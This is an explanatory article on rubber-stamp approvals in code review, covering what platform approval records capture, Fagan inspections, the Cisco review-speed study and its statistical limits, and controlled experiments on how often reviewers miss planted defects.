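# Rubber-stamp approvals and thoroughness in software code review

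## How code review works and what an approval records

In code review, someone other than the author of a change to a program's source code (the instructions programmers write for a computer) examines the change. Most software teams require a second person's approval before a change can enter the shared code. Approving takes one click and, by custom, the comment "LGTM", for "looks good to me". Programmers call an approval a rubber stamp when the reviewer hasn't looked closely enough to find the problems that reviews are meant to catch. It is hard to establish how often this happens and how much harm it does, because careful and careless approvals leave almost the same record.

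### One change, from submission to merge

Suppose an online shop gives free delivery on orders above £50, and its owners decide that an order of exactly £50 should qualify too. One line of the shop's code tests whether the order total is greater than 50. A developer takes a copy of the code, changes "greater than" (>) to "greater than or equal to" (>=) and saves the edit as a commit, a labelled snapshot of the code. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring that commit into the shared code, and gives the reason for the change in a sentence or two. Other names for a pull request include "patch" in open-source projects, "CL" at Google and "diff" at Meta (Kudrjavets and Rastogi, 2023, *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?*).

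Next, a bot, a team leader or the author finds a reviewer, according to the outline of the usual process in *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells* (Doğan and Tüzün, 2022). A reviewer who is busy may decline. The one who accepts opens the pull request and sees the diff, which shows the lines the author removed and added, in this case one of each. GitHub, a widely used platform for hosting code, recommends in its guide *Reviewing proposed changes in a pull request* that reviewers go through a change one file at a time. The reviewer can comment on any line and mark each finished file as "Viewed", which collapses it.

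The diff in this example is correct, so a reviewer who reads only the diff will find nothing wrong. But the shop's basket page still has the sentence "Spend more than £50 for free delivery", which is now false. It doesn't appear in the diff because the author didn't change the file that contains it. A reviewer who thinks to search for it leaves a comment and chooses "Request changes". The author corrects the sentence in another commit, and the reviewer looks again and chooses "Approve". Someone with permission then merges the pull request, which puts both commits into the shared code.

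Branch protection, a group of platform settings that block a merge until certain conditions are met, makes the author wait for the reviewer. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can require a given number of approvals from people with permission to change the code, and can also require automated checks, such as the project's tests, to pass. Without such a rule, even a reviewer's "Request changes" doesn't block the merge. A team can also let a pull request merge automatically once it meets every condition, so if approval is the last one outstanding, approving the pull request merges the code.

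By default, the protection rules do not bind administrators, and an author can still push commits after a reviewer approves the change. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from an open-source security foundation, warns that the merged code can then differ from the code the reviewer accepted, either through carelessness or because an attacker waited until after the approval to add a change. GitHub offers an optional setting that cancels an approval when the diff changes.

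### What the platform stores

When a reviewer presses "Approve", GitHub creates a short record. GitHub's API documentation, *REST API endpoints for pull request reviews*, lists the record's contents: the account that submitted the review, that account's relation to the project, the state ("approved"), the time of submission, the identifier of the commit under review, and a written comment. The reviewer can leave the comment empty when approving, but not when requesting changes.

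The record has no field for when the reviewer opened the diff, which files were on the screen, how long they stayed there or what the reviewer understood of them. The "Viewed" mark comes closest, but it is a reading aid that does not appear in the review record, and anyone can tick it without reading. Much of the work of a good review also happens outside the review tool. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025), a study of how reviewers think, describes them moving between issue trackers, requirements databases, team chats and test reports to collect information. The record would show the comment about the false sentence on the basket page, but not the search that turned it up.

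Even the stored fields support fewer conclusions than they seem to. The account does not prove that a person submitted the approval, because a program with the right access token can submit one through the same interface. Such programs include coding agents, which are AI systems that write code and carry out tasks such as opening pull requests. The time marks only the end of the review, so an approval four hours after the request may follow four hours of reading or one minute. The commit identifier is more useful because comparing it with the version the team merged reveals any commit added after the approval. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* describes "Approve" as a signal that the changes are ready to merge. This is a verdict on the code and does not describe how the reviewer reached it.

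### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Reviewers at IBM kept a much fuller record in the 1970s. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described a formal procedure for finding errors in a program before anyone tested it. The recommended team had four members: a trained moderator (preferably from an unrelated project), the designer, the coder and a tester.

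1. Each member prepared alone, studying the material along with checklists of the errors that recent inspections had found most often.
2. The team met, and a reader talked it through the work, covering every piece of logic at least once. The purpose was to find errors and nothing else; Fagan told teams not to hunt for solutions in the meeting.
3. The moderator noted each error, its type and its severity (major or minor), and issued a written report within a day.
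4. The coder fixed the errors.
5. The moderator checked the fixes. If more than five percent of the material had changed, the team had to inspect all of it again.

For systems programming, such as work on operating systems, Fagan also gave rates of 125 lines of code an hour for preparation and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, a thousand lines would take each inspector eight hours of preparation and nearly seven hours of meetings. He advised sessions of no more than two hours, because most teams found fewer errors after that. He called these rates conservative, and a team writing business software at the insurer Aetna went four to six times faster.

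| | Fagan's inspection report | An approval on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| People | The programmer, the tester and the moderator, by name | The approving account |
| Time | Person-hours of preparation, meeting, rework and follow-up | The moment of submission |
| Material | The number of lines | The identifier of the commit |
| Problems found | Every error, by type and severity | Whatever the reviewer chose to write |

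The sample form in Fagan's paper records 9.0 person-hours of preparation and 8.8 person-hours in the meeting. The accompanying error list includes a wrong variable on line 69, which the moderator classified as a major logic error.

Such logs let a team estimate what its inspections had missed. Fagan defined error detection efficiency as the percentage of the errors in a product before an inspection that the inspection found. At Aetna, inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements and later testing found another 8, for an efficiency of 82 percent. This figure comes from one program of 4,439 statements and counts only the errors that somebody eventually noticed, so the true share may have been lower. An approval alone does not allow even this rough estimate, because it records neither the number of defects found nor the effort that went into finding them.

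Doğan and Tüzün say teams gave up the meetings because of their cost, their poor fit with fast development in short cycles, and the growth of large teams whose members work in different places. Their replacement is called "modern code review", a term that Bacchelli and Bird (2013) popularized in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* for review that is informal, tool-based and regular. NASA still recommends peer reviews or inspections for all software components critical to safety or mission success, and keeps a standard for formal inspections.

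With the new form, nobody has to book a room, changes can go through one at a time, and the author can have an answer the same day. But preparation is no longer a separate step with its own hours, and reading no longer has a set pace. A thread of comments has replaced the classified list of errors, and in it a serious defect and a remark about spacing look much alike. Companies still time reviews, and the industry measures that Kudrjavets and Rastogi collect are times to first response, to acceptance and to merge. At large firms, they find that reviewers are expected to respond within about 24 hours. These measures all track how long the author waits rather than how long the reviewer spends reading.

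### What a review is for

Teams want several things from code review, so whether an approval was adequate depends on what the review was for. Bacchelli and Bird observed, interviewed and surveyed developers and managers at Microsoft and classified hundreds of review comments by hand. People gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but the reviews were less about defects than they expected and more about spreading knowledge of the code, keeping the team aware of changes and finding alternative solutions. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper arguing that coding agents make human inspection obsolete, relies on this result. The result is weaker support than it appears, because review can be worthwhile for the few serious defects it stops even if most comments concern style.

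*Critique*, a book chapter on Google's in-house review tool, says the main goal of review there is code that people can read and maintain. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) studied the practice at Google through 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of 9 million reviewed changes. According to Alastair Reid's notes on that study, what people expect from a review depends on the relationship between author and reviewer. They expect it to educate new team members and maintain house norms. Between other teammates, the expectations include preventing accidents, and between teams, the purpose is gatekeeping, or controlling what may enter the code. Reviewers who check the design of a change ask whether it is a sensible way to build the thing, which they can answer without tracing every line.

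The UK Health Security Agency's *Branch protection rules* require its teams to use a pull request and at least one approval for a change, and forbid settings that let anyone bypass the pull request. Rules like these serve security and accountability because they prevent any one person from altering the software unnoticed. An auditor can check whether a team complied by looking for the approval.

So an approval can serve one purpose of review and fail another. If a newcomer reads the delivery change to learn how the shop calculates its prices, and approves it without thinking of the basket page, the review has spread knowledge and satisfied the auditor, but the false sentence still goes live. A rubber-stamp approval would also satisfy the auditor, but it wouldn't spread knowledge or catch the error.

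### Rubber stamps and their look-alikes

Doğan and Tüzün list the "LGTM review" among seven bad practices and define it as one in which the reviewer performs a lax review and directly approves the change. Any such definition concerns how the reviewer examined the change, so a careless approval counts even if the code has no defects, and a careful review that misses a defect does not. A reviewer who corrects a spelling mistake in the first file and skips the other nine has also rubber-stamped the change, so a written comment doesn't prove that a review was thorough.

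All 32 experienced developers whom Doğan and Tüzün surveyed accepted the definition, but many doubted that anyone could detect the practice reliably. One explained in an interview that they sometimes find nothing wrong with a change and approve it immediately, which the definition would wrongly count as a bad practice. Doğan and Tüzün took this objection seriously and left the practice out when they measured the other six in 226,292 reviews from eight open-source projects. They were right to leave it out, because careful reading of sound code also produces an approval with no comment, and the platform stores the same fields for that approval as for one given without thought.

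A change that nobody reviewed can also look like a rubber stamp, especially in statistics that count changes merged without discussion. An administrator may have bypassed the rules to merge it, or the project may practise commit-then-review, in which reviewers look at code after it is merged. Some projects let authors approve their own changes, which GitHub does not allow. On Gerrit, another review platform, core developers of the office suite LibreOffice may give their own change a "+2", the mark of approval. The project's guidelines explain that authors do this to signal that the change needs no review. Doğan and Tüzün classify unreviewed and self-reviewed changes separately, as "lack of review". This distinction is useful because no second person has approved the code in these cases, and a team can prevent them by changing permissions. Branch protection settings cannot detect a rubber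 stamp, because it comes from a second person who had permission to approve the change but did not look at it.

A quick approval of a trivial change can also be a proper review. If an author corrects a typo in a code comment, which has no effect on how the program runs, five seconds may be enough to check the whole change. Deciding what is trivial is difficult, and the size of the diff is a poor guide. The delivery change adds one character to one line, but it alters what customers pay.

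## Reading speed, change size and the defects reviewers find

Advice on code review often includes three limits: review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, go no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. They come from a study at Cisco published in 2006 by Jason Cohen, the founder of Smart Bear (now SmartBear), which sells code review software. The Cisco data are weak evidence for these limits, which a team could otherwise use to judge an approval by the size of the change and the time the reviewer spent on it. Better evidence, from developers who checked their own programs, points to a slower pace of at most 200 lines an hour.

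### The Cisco study

Cohen summarized the work in a CM Crossroads article, *largest case study code reviews ever*. For ten months, 50 developers working on MeetingPlace, Cisco's audio and video conferencing software, had colleagues review every change before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. They used SmartBear's own product, Code Collaborator, which showed the old and new code side by side and let reviewers attach comments to particular lines. Reviewers logged defects separately from ordinary comments, with a type and a severity, and the author could not check in the change until every reviewer agreed that no defects remained. For each review, the tool recorded the number of lines and, unlike GitHub's approval record, the person-hours and the number of defects.

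The study relied on review rate, the number of lines reviewed per hour, and defect density, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that he counts every line in a file, including comments and blank lines, because reviewers often find problems in comments too.

The researchers did not fully trust the tool's defect log, so they picked 300 reviews at random and counted the defects by reading the discussions, according to Conley's blog post *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, which quotes at length from the study's chapter in Cohen's book. They defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review, so renaming a variable for clarity counted as much as fixing a wrong price. By this definition, reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. They found none in 61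 percent of the reviews, and the rates in the rest were spread evenly between 10 and 130 per thousand.

Cohen then plotted defect density against change size and against review speed. Changes of fewer than 200 lines often had several times the average density, and density fell sharply above 200 lines. He called 200 lines "a good limit" and 400 "the absolute maximum". Reviewers who went slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. Above 450 lines an hour, density was below average in 87 percent of cases. Cohen wrote that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

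The 87 percent of fast reviews that were below average should be compared with about 68 percent of all reviews, not with 50 percent, assuming that both figures describe the same sample. The 61 percent of reviews that found nothing were below average whatever their speed. If the rest were spread evenly from 10 to 130, about another 7 percent of all reviews also fell below the average of 32. Fast reviews still did worse than reviews overall, but the difference is smaller than it would be if half of all reviews were below average.

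Cohen derived the one-hour limit from the other two, arguing that if nobody should review more than 400 lines at once or go faster than 400 lines an hour, nobody should review for more than an hour. This doesn't follow, because a reviewer who obeys the speed limit needs *at least* an hour for 400 lines, and one who reads 200 lines an hour needs two. The one-hour limit has some other support. By Conley's account, the chapter reports a steep drop in effectiveness after about an hour, and Cohen also appeals to a general finding that concentration fades after 60 to 90 minutes. Fagan's limit for inspection meetings was two hours.

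The developers at Cisco did not keep within these limits. Their reviews averaged 1,280 lines (3.2 million divided by 2,500), more than three times Cohen's maximum. At 500 lines an hour, a review that long takes over two and a half hours. A few very large changes may account for much of the average, and the researchers removed some of the data before analysing the rest.

More important, nobody assigned the reviewers to read quickly or slowly, so fast and slow reviews may have differed in other ways. Cohen described one such difference to Dr. Dobb's. When a team knows that code is risky, it gives the job to its best people and reviews their work with extra care, "calling out every little thing". Such a review is slow, and its defect density is high partly because the code is risky and the reviewers are fussy. Cohen was warning managers against judging individual programmers by defect counts,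 but the warning also applies to using those counts to find the best reading speed.

### The promise of 70 to 90 percent

SmartBear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says that a reviewer who spreads 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should get a yield of 70 to 90 percent. Yield is the same measure as Fagan's error detection efficiency, so the reviewer would catch seven to nine of every ten defects. SmartBear repeats the claim in *Best Practices for Code Review*, a web page that also offers a free trial of the company's review tool. It gives no data or source for the claim in either place.

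The defect densities from Cisco cannot be the source, because calculating a yield requires knowing how many defects the code contained, and Cohen's team counted only the ones that reviewers found. The white paper defines defect density as the number found, "not how many there are". At Aetna, Fagan estimated the total by counting defects that turned up later, but the summaries of the Cisco study mention no such count.

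The range may come from formal inspections, since Fagan's 82 percent falls inside it. SmartBear holds that its lightweight reviews find as many bugs as formal ones, but the Cisco study could not test that because, as Conley points out, no one carried out formal inspections for comparison. Without such a test, the yield of a formal inspection is a poor guide to what one person will find in a diff.

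Later sources also state SmartBear's claims more firmly. The white paper suggests reviewing at least 20 to 33 percent of the code if there is no time to review all of it, on the theory that authors take more care when their work might be checked. The later web page presents this as something the Cisco study "found", but Cisco's developers reviewed every change, so the study had no spot checks to measure. Course notes titled *Modern Code Review*, a title they share with the Google study, go further and present the 400-line and 60-minute rules as "rigid numerical limits" on human comprehension.

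### One line count in two ratios

Part of the fall in density at high speed is simple arithmetic. Written out, the two ratios are:

- review rate = lines ÷ hours
- defect density = 1,000 × defects found ÷ lines

Reading speed is the number of lines divided by the hours spent reviewing them, and defect density is the number of defects found divided by the number of lines. A larger change therefore raises the speed and lowers the density, unless the hours and defects grow in proportion. For example, if a reviewer spends half an hour on each of two changes and finds one defect in each, the larger change has the higher reading speed and the lower defect density.

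| | Small change | Large change |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 50 | 500 |
| Time | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Defects found | 1 | 1 |
| Review rate | 100 lines an hour | 1,000 lines an hour |
| Defect density | 20 per thousand lines | 2 per thousand lines |

On a chart, the second review looks ten times as fast and a tenth as effective. Those ratios could come from a reviewer who skimmed 500 lines of new code. They could also come from a reviewer who read 50 lines of new logic as carefully as the 50 in the small change, if the other 450 came from renaming a function with an automatic tool.

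Multiplying reading speed (lines per hour) by defect density (defects found per 1,000 lines) gives 1,000 times the number of defects found per hour. So if reviewers find defects at a steady hourly rate, doubling their reading speed halves the defect density.

Cisco's reviewers seem to have found defects at a nearly steady rate. Conley quotes the chapter as reporting that 94 percent of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour regardless of size, and SmartBear tells teams to expect about 15. At exactly 15 an hour, a reviewer would find 50 defects per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 32 (the study's average) at about 470, and 15 at 1,000. Cohen's speed limit is close to 470, so it may simply be the speed above which a steady reviewer's defect density falls below the average. The calculation is rough, since most of the sampled reviews found no defects, but it gives a reason to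 doubt that anything about the reviewer changes at 400 or 500 lines an hour.

The same pattern appears in older data from formal inspections. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), which applies lessons from code inspection, reports measurements that Russell published in 1991. The last column of the table below is the product of the first two.

| Lines inspected per hour | Errors found per thousand lines | Errors found per hour |
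|---|---|---|
| 150 | 37 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 15 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 8 | 6.0 |

Errors found per line fell by 78 percent as reading speed rose fivefold, while errors found per hour hardly changed. In a second set of figures, from Basili and Perricone, errors found per thousand lines fell from 16 to 6 as the speed rose from 50 to 200 lines an hour, and errors found per hour rose from 0.8 to 1.2.

Fast reading could still be harmful. If Russell's inspectors were all reading similar code, each error took about ten minutes to find, and a team that read five times as fast would have missed most of the errors. Speed would then matter a great deal, though there would be no threshold at which it began to matter. But if the fast inspectors were reading code with few errors, they would have found few more by slowing down. We can't tell which happened from errors per line and lines per hour alone.

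Conley reports that the researchers saw no clear correlation at Cisco between the speed of a review and the amount of code. Two reviewers could spend very different amounts of time on the same code. This finding counts against the simplest version of the arithmetic explanation, because if reviewers had spent half an hour on everything, large changes would have had the highest review rates.

The way defects are counted may also help explain the high densities of small changes. Reviewers find defects in whole numbers, so a ten-line change has a density of either zero or at least 100 defects per thousand lines, while a thousand-line change can have a density of 1. Even if every line had the same chance of containing a defect that the reviewer catches, the highest points on the chart would belong to small changes. Many small changes would also have a density of zero, so a reader could draw different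 conclusions from the average than from the peaks.

Nobody knew how many defects the changes behind these figures really had. If the 50-line change in the example had two defects and the 500-line change had one, the reviewer caught half the defects in the first and all of them in the second. The second review would have been the better one, even though it found a tenth as many defects per line. Large changes may well have fewer defects per line, because moved files, renamed functions and generated code can add hundreds of lines with little new logic.

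Cohen's team faced this problem when they studied what they called author preparation. In about 15 percent of the reviews, the author had annotated the change to guide reviewers through it, and those reviews found hardly any defects. In his CM Crossroads article, Cohen gave two opposite explanations. Authors might have noticed and fixed their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have lulled reviewers into checking only what the author pointed out. His team read a sample of the reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code, and chose the first explanation. Conley, reading the same chapter, found the second more believable. The evidence that reviewers were paying attention supports Cohen's explanation, but it doesn't show how many defects remained in the code. Without that number, a low defect density can mean either good code or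 a bad review.

### Developers who checked their own programs

*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) avoids much of this problem by using records from the Personal Software Process (PSP). In this training method, developers write a series of programs and log their time and mistakes. For each defect, they note the stage at which they introduced it and the stage at which they removed it.

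Developers can use those notes to estimate what a review missed. After writing a program, the developer reviews it, compiles it (which exposes some errors automatically) and tests it. If the review catches six defects, and compiling and testing turn up another four that were already there, the review removed 60 percent. Kemerer and Paulk called this share defect removal effectiveness. Its formula doesn't include the number of lines, so effectiveness no longer falls automatically when a review is faster, though it still can.

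They analysed two data sets, of 371 and 246 programs, using regression and mixed models. Regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors fixed. Mixed models also account for several programs coming from the same developer. Ability was one of the factors the researchers held fixed. This was necessary because a skilled programmer might both read at a different pace and miss fewer errors, and in a plain comparison of fast and slow reviews, the effect of skill could then look like an effect of pace.

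The review rate made a significant difference to effectiveness even after controlling for ability and other features of the process. At 200 lines an hour or less, the rate that PSP recommends, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in design reviews and more than half of those in code reviews. The code review figure is well below SmartBear's 70 to 90 percent.

This is stronger evidence than the Cisco correlation because Kemerer and Paulk compared the defects found with an estimate of the defects present, and accounted for who was doing the work. But it was not an experiment, because the developers chose their own speeds. PSP also counts all the time spent in a stage, including time spent dealing with each defect, so a review that finds many defects takes longer. Defects could therefore be causing some of the slowness associated with good results. The calculation also omits errors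 that neither the review nor later testing exposed, so the real percentages were probably lower.

The largest difference from an ordinary pull request is that PSP developers review their own code. Authors know what their code is for and how it fits together, so they might read it faster than a colleague could, but they can also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also used data from PSP courses, recommends that all developers review their own work. In its data, design reviews caught 53 percent of the defects introduced during design.

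*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) provides some evidence on colleagues reading at about the PSP pace, using work logs from several stages of software projects. At one organization, developers reviewed their own code at over 700 lines an hour, with a yield of 14 percent. Peer reviews went at a little over 200 lines an hour, with a yield of 68 percent. Yield, like Kemerer and Paulk's measure, avoids the shared-denominator problem. But the large gap shouldn't be attributed to speed alone, because peer review brought in a second person, and developers reviewed their own code at around the time they ran a static analysis tool, a program that searches code for errors without running it. The result is consistent with a limit of about 200 lines an hour for peer review but doesn't establish one.

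### Large changes at Microsoft and Google

Studies at large companies provide more evidence on the size of changes than on reading speed. In *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), Bosu, Greiler and Bird examined 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The proportion of comments that a change's author would find useful fell as the number of files in the change rose. The decline became noticeable only at around 20 files, so it does not support a limit as low as 200 lines, which a change to a single file can easily exceed.

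This measure is the share of comments that were useful. It has an advantage over defect density because it is calculated without the number of lines or files, but it can be misleading as a guide to thoroughness. A reviewer who leaves one useful comment on a 30-file change and ignores 29 of the files scores 100 percent, while one who reads everything and leaves ten comments, six of them useful, scores 60 percent.

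Useful comments are also mostly about things other than bugs. Greiler, one of the three researchers, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that only a very small percentage of the comments they studied had anything to do with bugs. A falling share of useful comments may mean that reviewers of large changes miss more defects, but it doesn't directly measure how many they miss.

Unfamiliar code could also explain part of the decline. When reviewers at Microsoft saw a part of the code for the first time, the developers who wrote the change found only about a third of their comments useful. By the third review of the same part, the share was about two-thirds. A change that touches 30 files is likely to include code the reviewer doesn't know. If this is the main cause, splitting the change into smaller ones will help only if each piece goes to someone who knows that part of the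 code.

Turzo and Bosu found a similar association in open-source software, where reviews of changes with more added or modified lines tended to be less useful. According to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Barnard and Price reported in 1994 that inspectors found 72 percent more errors when the pieces of code were smaller. The same source calls it surprising that, as of 2007, no experiment had systematically varied the size of the pieces. Several kinds of evidence therefore favour smaller changes, but they don't agree on how small the changes should be.

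The course notes mentioned above cite a 2025 study in which Mariotto and colleagues examined 212,687 pull requests, and report that between 66 and 75 percent of detected defects were in pull requests of 200 to 400 lines. That percentage depends on how much code arrives in changes of that size. If most of a project's code came in 300-line pull requests, most of its detected defects would be there too, even if reviewers read those no better than any others.

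*Code Review as Decision-Making* reports that Sadowski and colleagues found a median of less than four hours between submission and acceptance at Google. That includes waiting time, so it doesn't show how fast reviewers read. Sadowski and colleagues also found a median of four reviews per developer per week, which helps in estimating how much time slow reading would take. If each review covered 200 lines, a developer reading 200 lines an hour would spend four hours a week on reviews. At 400 lines each, the reviews would take a full working day.

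### Which limits hold, and for what code

| Advice | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Read at most 200 lines an hour | Kemerer and Paulk's PSP data, with controls for ability | Supported for developers reviewing their own course programs; plausible for peer review |
| Read at most 400 to 500 lines an hour | Defect density at Cisco | Rule of thumb |
| Review at most 200 to 400 lines at once | Defect density at Cisco | Rule of thumb, though several studies favour smaller changes |
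| Stop after 60 to 90 minutes | Cisco's drop after an hour, and general findings on concentration | Rule of thumb |
| Expect to find 70 to 90 percent of defects | No data given | Unsupported |

A team that wants a starting point could try 200 lines in an hour. That is within every limit in the table, while 400 lines at the PSP rate would take two hours and exceed the time limit. Reviews did reasonably well at 200 lines an hour, but Kemerer and Paulk did not show that they go wrong at 250, and the steady hourly rates in Russell's data suggest a gradual loss as reading gets faster.

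The lines-per-hour figure also depends on what the lines contain. PSP developers reviewed programs they had just written, in which nearly all the code was new to the project and familiar to them. A pull request usually alters existing code, so the reviewer also has to read unchanged code around the diff, which isn't included in the line count. Reading 200 lines an hour may be much too fast for a dense calculation inside an old system and needlessly slow for a configuration file that a tool generated. Cohen also counted comments and blank lines, which gives a higher speed than counting only code.

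Limits on reading speed don't work for very small changes. A reviewer who glances at the one-line edit to the online shop's free-delivery rule for ten seconds and approves it has read at 360 lines an hour, well within SmartBear's limit, but has missed the false sentence on the basket page. SmartBear advises in its white paper that any review, even of a single line, should take at least five minutes, because one line can have consequences throughout a system. For a one-line change, that is 12 lines an hour. SmartBear gives no measurements to support the five-minute minimum, but the reason is sound, and the reviewer would spend most of that time on code outside the diff.

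## Controlled experiments on what reviewers find and miss

Cohen's team counted the defects that Cisco's reviewers found, but nobody knew how many the reviewers had missed. To measure misses, researchers write a code change with known defects and ask developers to review it. They can then calculate a miss rate, the percentage of reviewers who overlooked a given defect. They can also randomly assign reviewers to different conditions.

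In three controlled experiments, between 35 and 97 percent of developers missed a given defect when given no hint about what to look for. Most of them appear to have made a reasonable effort, so these miss rates provide a baseline for judging a suspected rubber stamp.

### Three code changes with planted defects

In each experiment, volunteers reviewed a short piece of Java code in a browser tool that resembles Gerrit. The researchers recruited them through professional contacts, social media and online forums, and promised to donate five dollars to charity for each valid participant.

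Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The version shown to 80 of them allowed SQL injection. It pasted an employee ID straight into a database command, so an attacker could enter part of a command instead of an ID and change what the database did. The other 66 saw a version that accepted a whole number without checking its limits, so a user could gain by entering a negative one. Both flaws arise because the program trusts its input, but SQL injection is a textbook attack. Both versions also contained an ordinary bug in how they handled a corner case, which is an unusual or borderline value.

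*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) used a 160-line change that registers users of a web service. When a database error occurs, the code writes the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambles passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. The researchers gave 33 of the 150 participants no special instructions and told the other 117 that they were interested in security problems.

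In *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022), 106 participants reviewed five files of 44 to 63 lines. One file should give a 10 percent discount to customers at membership levels 2 to 4, but it tests whether the level is greater than 2, so customers at level 2 pay full price. Replacing ">" with ">=" fixes this, and the same change fixes the shop's free-delivery rule. In another file, a missing "break" statement makes the program continue from the UK's shipping rate to the default rate, which doubles the charge.

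| Planted defect | Condition | Found by | Missed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | No hint | 52 of 80 | 35% |
| Unchecked number | No hint | 14 of 66 | 79% |
| Corner case in the vacation code | No hint | 76 of 146 | 48% |
| Password in the log | No hint | 1 of 33 | 97% |
| Password in the log | Told to look for security problems | 54 of 117 | 54% |
| MD5 | No hint | 7 of 33 | 79% |
| MD5 | Told to look for security problems | 73 of 117 | 38% |
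| Discount error | In the first file | 34 of 56 | 39% |
| Discount error | In the last file | 18 of 50 | 64% |
| Missing "break" | In the first file | 26 of 50 | 48% |
| Missing "break" | In the last file | 24 of 56 | 57% |

Lack of effort probably doesn't explain most of the misses. All three teams excluded people who quit early or didn't seem to take part properly. Fregnan's participants had the first file, about 45 lines long, on their screens for 8.6 minutes on average, yet 30 of the 106 found neither defect. Participants who found the corner-case bug in the vacation code had evidently been reading it, but they were not significantly better than the rest at finding the security flaw.

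The miss rates apply to these defects, which the researchers chose and tested in pilot runs. Easier bugs would have produced lower rates. It's also unclear whether reviewers at work would do better or worse. The participants didn't know the code and had nothing at stake, which probably made them miss more. But the changes were short and self-contained, and nobody had to search for something like the false sentence on the shop's basket page.

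### Telling reviewers what to look for

Across the two vulnerabilities in the 2022 experiment, reviewers made 12 percent of the possible detections when security was not mentioned and 54 percent when it was. Braz and colleagues say the mention made detection eight times more likely, but eight is a ratio of odds (finds divided by misses). The detection rate was about four and a half times as high with the mention.

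Many of the people who missed the password in the log had been focused on something else. One said they were "optimizing for code structure/readability/architecture instead of security". The only person to find it without a hint worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

Warning reviewers about a vulnerability doesn't give them the knowledge to recognize it. In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues told participants after the first review that the code contained a vulnerability, and invited those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. Even after the warning, 60 of the original 146 participants could not find the flaw in about 140 lines of code. Some had never learned about this kind of flaw, and others mistook the corner-case bug for the vulnerability.

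Directing attention to one kind of problem may also draw it away from others. Nobody who reread the vacation code newly reported the corner-case bug, but they had just been told to look for a vulnerability and may have seen no reason to mention it. In an experiment, Spadini and colleagues (2020) showed reviewers an earlier comment that pointed out one bug, expecting them to overlook bugs of other types. According to Fregnan and colleagues, the reviewers did not overlook them, and the comment reminded them of a kind of bug that developers don't usually look for.

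Checklists added little to a simple instruction to look for security problems. Braz's team gave that instruction to 117 people, of whom 35 also received a list of 22 questions and 41 received a list of seven, all relevant to the code. Both lists covered the two planted vulnerabilities. In each group, 46 percent found the password in the log, the same as with the instruction alone. For MD5, the figures were 57 percent with the long list, 68 percent with the short one and 61 percent with neither. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups this small.

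This may be partly because some participants read the checklist only after finishing the review, or ignored it. But a checklist, like a prompt, is also limited by what the reviewer knows. A question about the scrambling method won't help someone who believes, as one participant did, that MD5 is sound.

### Files at the end of the list

GitHub and Gerrit list the files in a change alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. To test whether this matters, Fregnan and colleagues renamed the two defective files so that each came first for some participants and last for others. Moving the discount error from first to last cut the share of people who found it from 61 to 36 percent. For the missing "break", the share fell less, from 52 to 43 percent, which could be chance. Participants also had the last file on screen for less time, 6.1 minutes against 8.6.

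The change was only about 250 lines long, so keeping within SmartBear's size limit would not prevent the effect. Most participants were unaware of it; 73 percent thought the position of the discount error had made no difference to them.

In *Breaking the Alphabet*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers, and 64 percent were concerned that the default file order might make them miss bugs. They also write that developers in Fregnan's experiment were 64 percent less likely to detect defects in the last file. This second figure is a fall in the odds of detection, and it applies only to the discount error. The share of people who found that error fell by about 41 percent.

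Evidence from real projects points the same way but is much weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that 56.7 percent of files in first position were later involved in a bug fix, rising to 61.5 percent of those in thirtieth. This is a loose measure of what a review missed, since more than half of the files were involved in a later fix whatever their position. A file's alphabetical position also depends on what it is for (test files, for instance, tend to come last), so the difference may have nothing to do with reviewers' attention.

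### Adding a second reviewer

A team that worries about missed defects can require two approvals instead of one. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler for telephone-switching software. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months, each covering about 300 lines on average. The researchers randomly set the size of each team at one, two or four reviewers, whom they drew at random from a pool of 11. They also varied whether one team inspected the code or two teams inspected it in separate sessions.

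Two reviewers found more defects per line than one, but four found no more than two. Two people inspecting in separate sessions did as well as two working together. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer in a single session, because the project dropped that arrangement as ineffective in early 1995. Timing is unlikely to explain the poor result of those seven, since inspections generally found more defects in the first months of the project than later.

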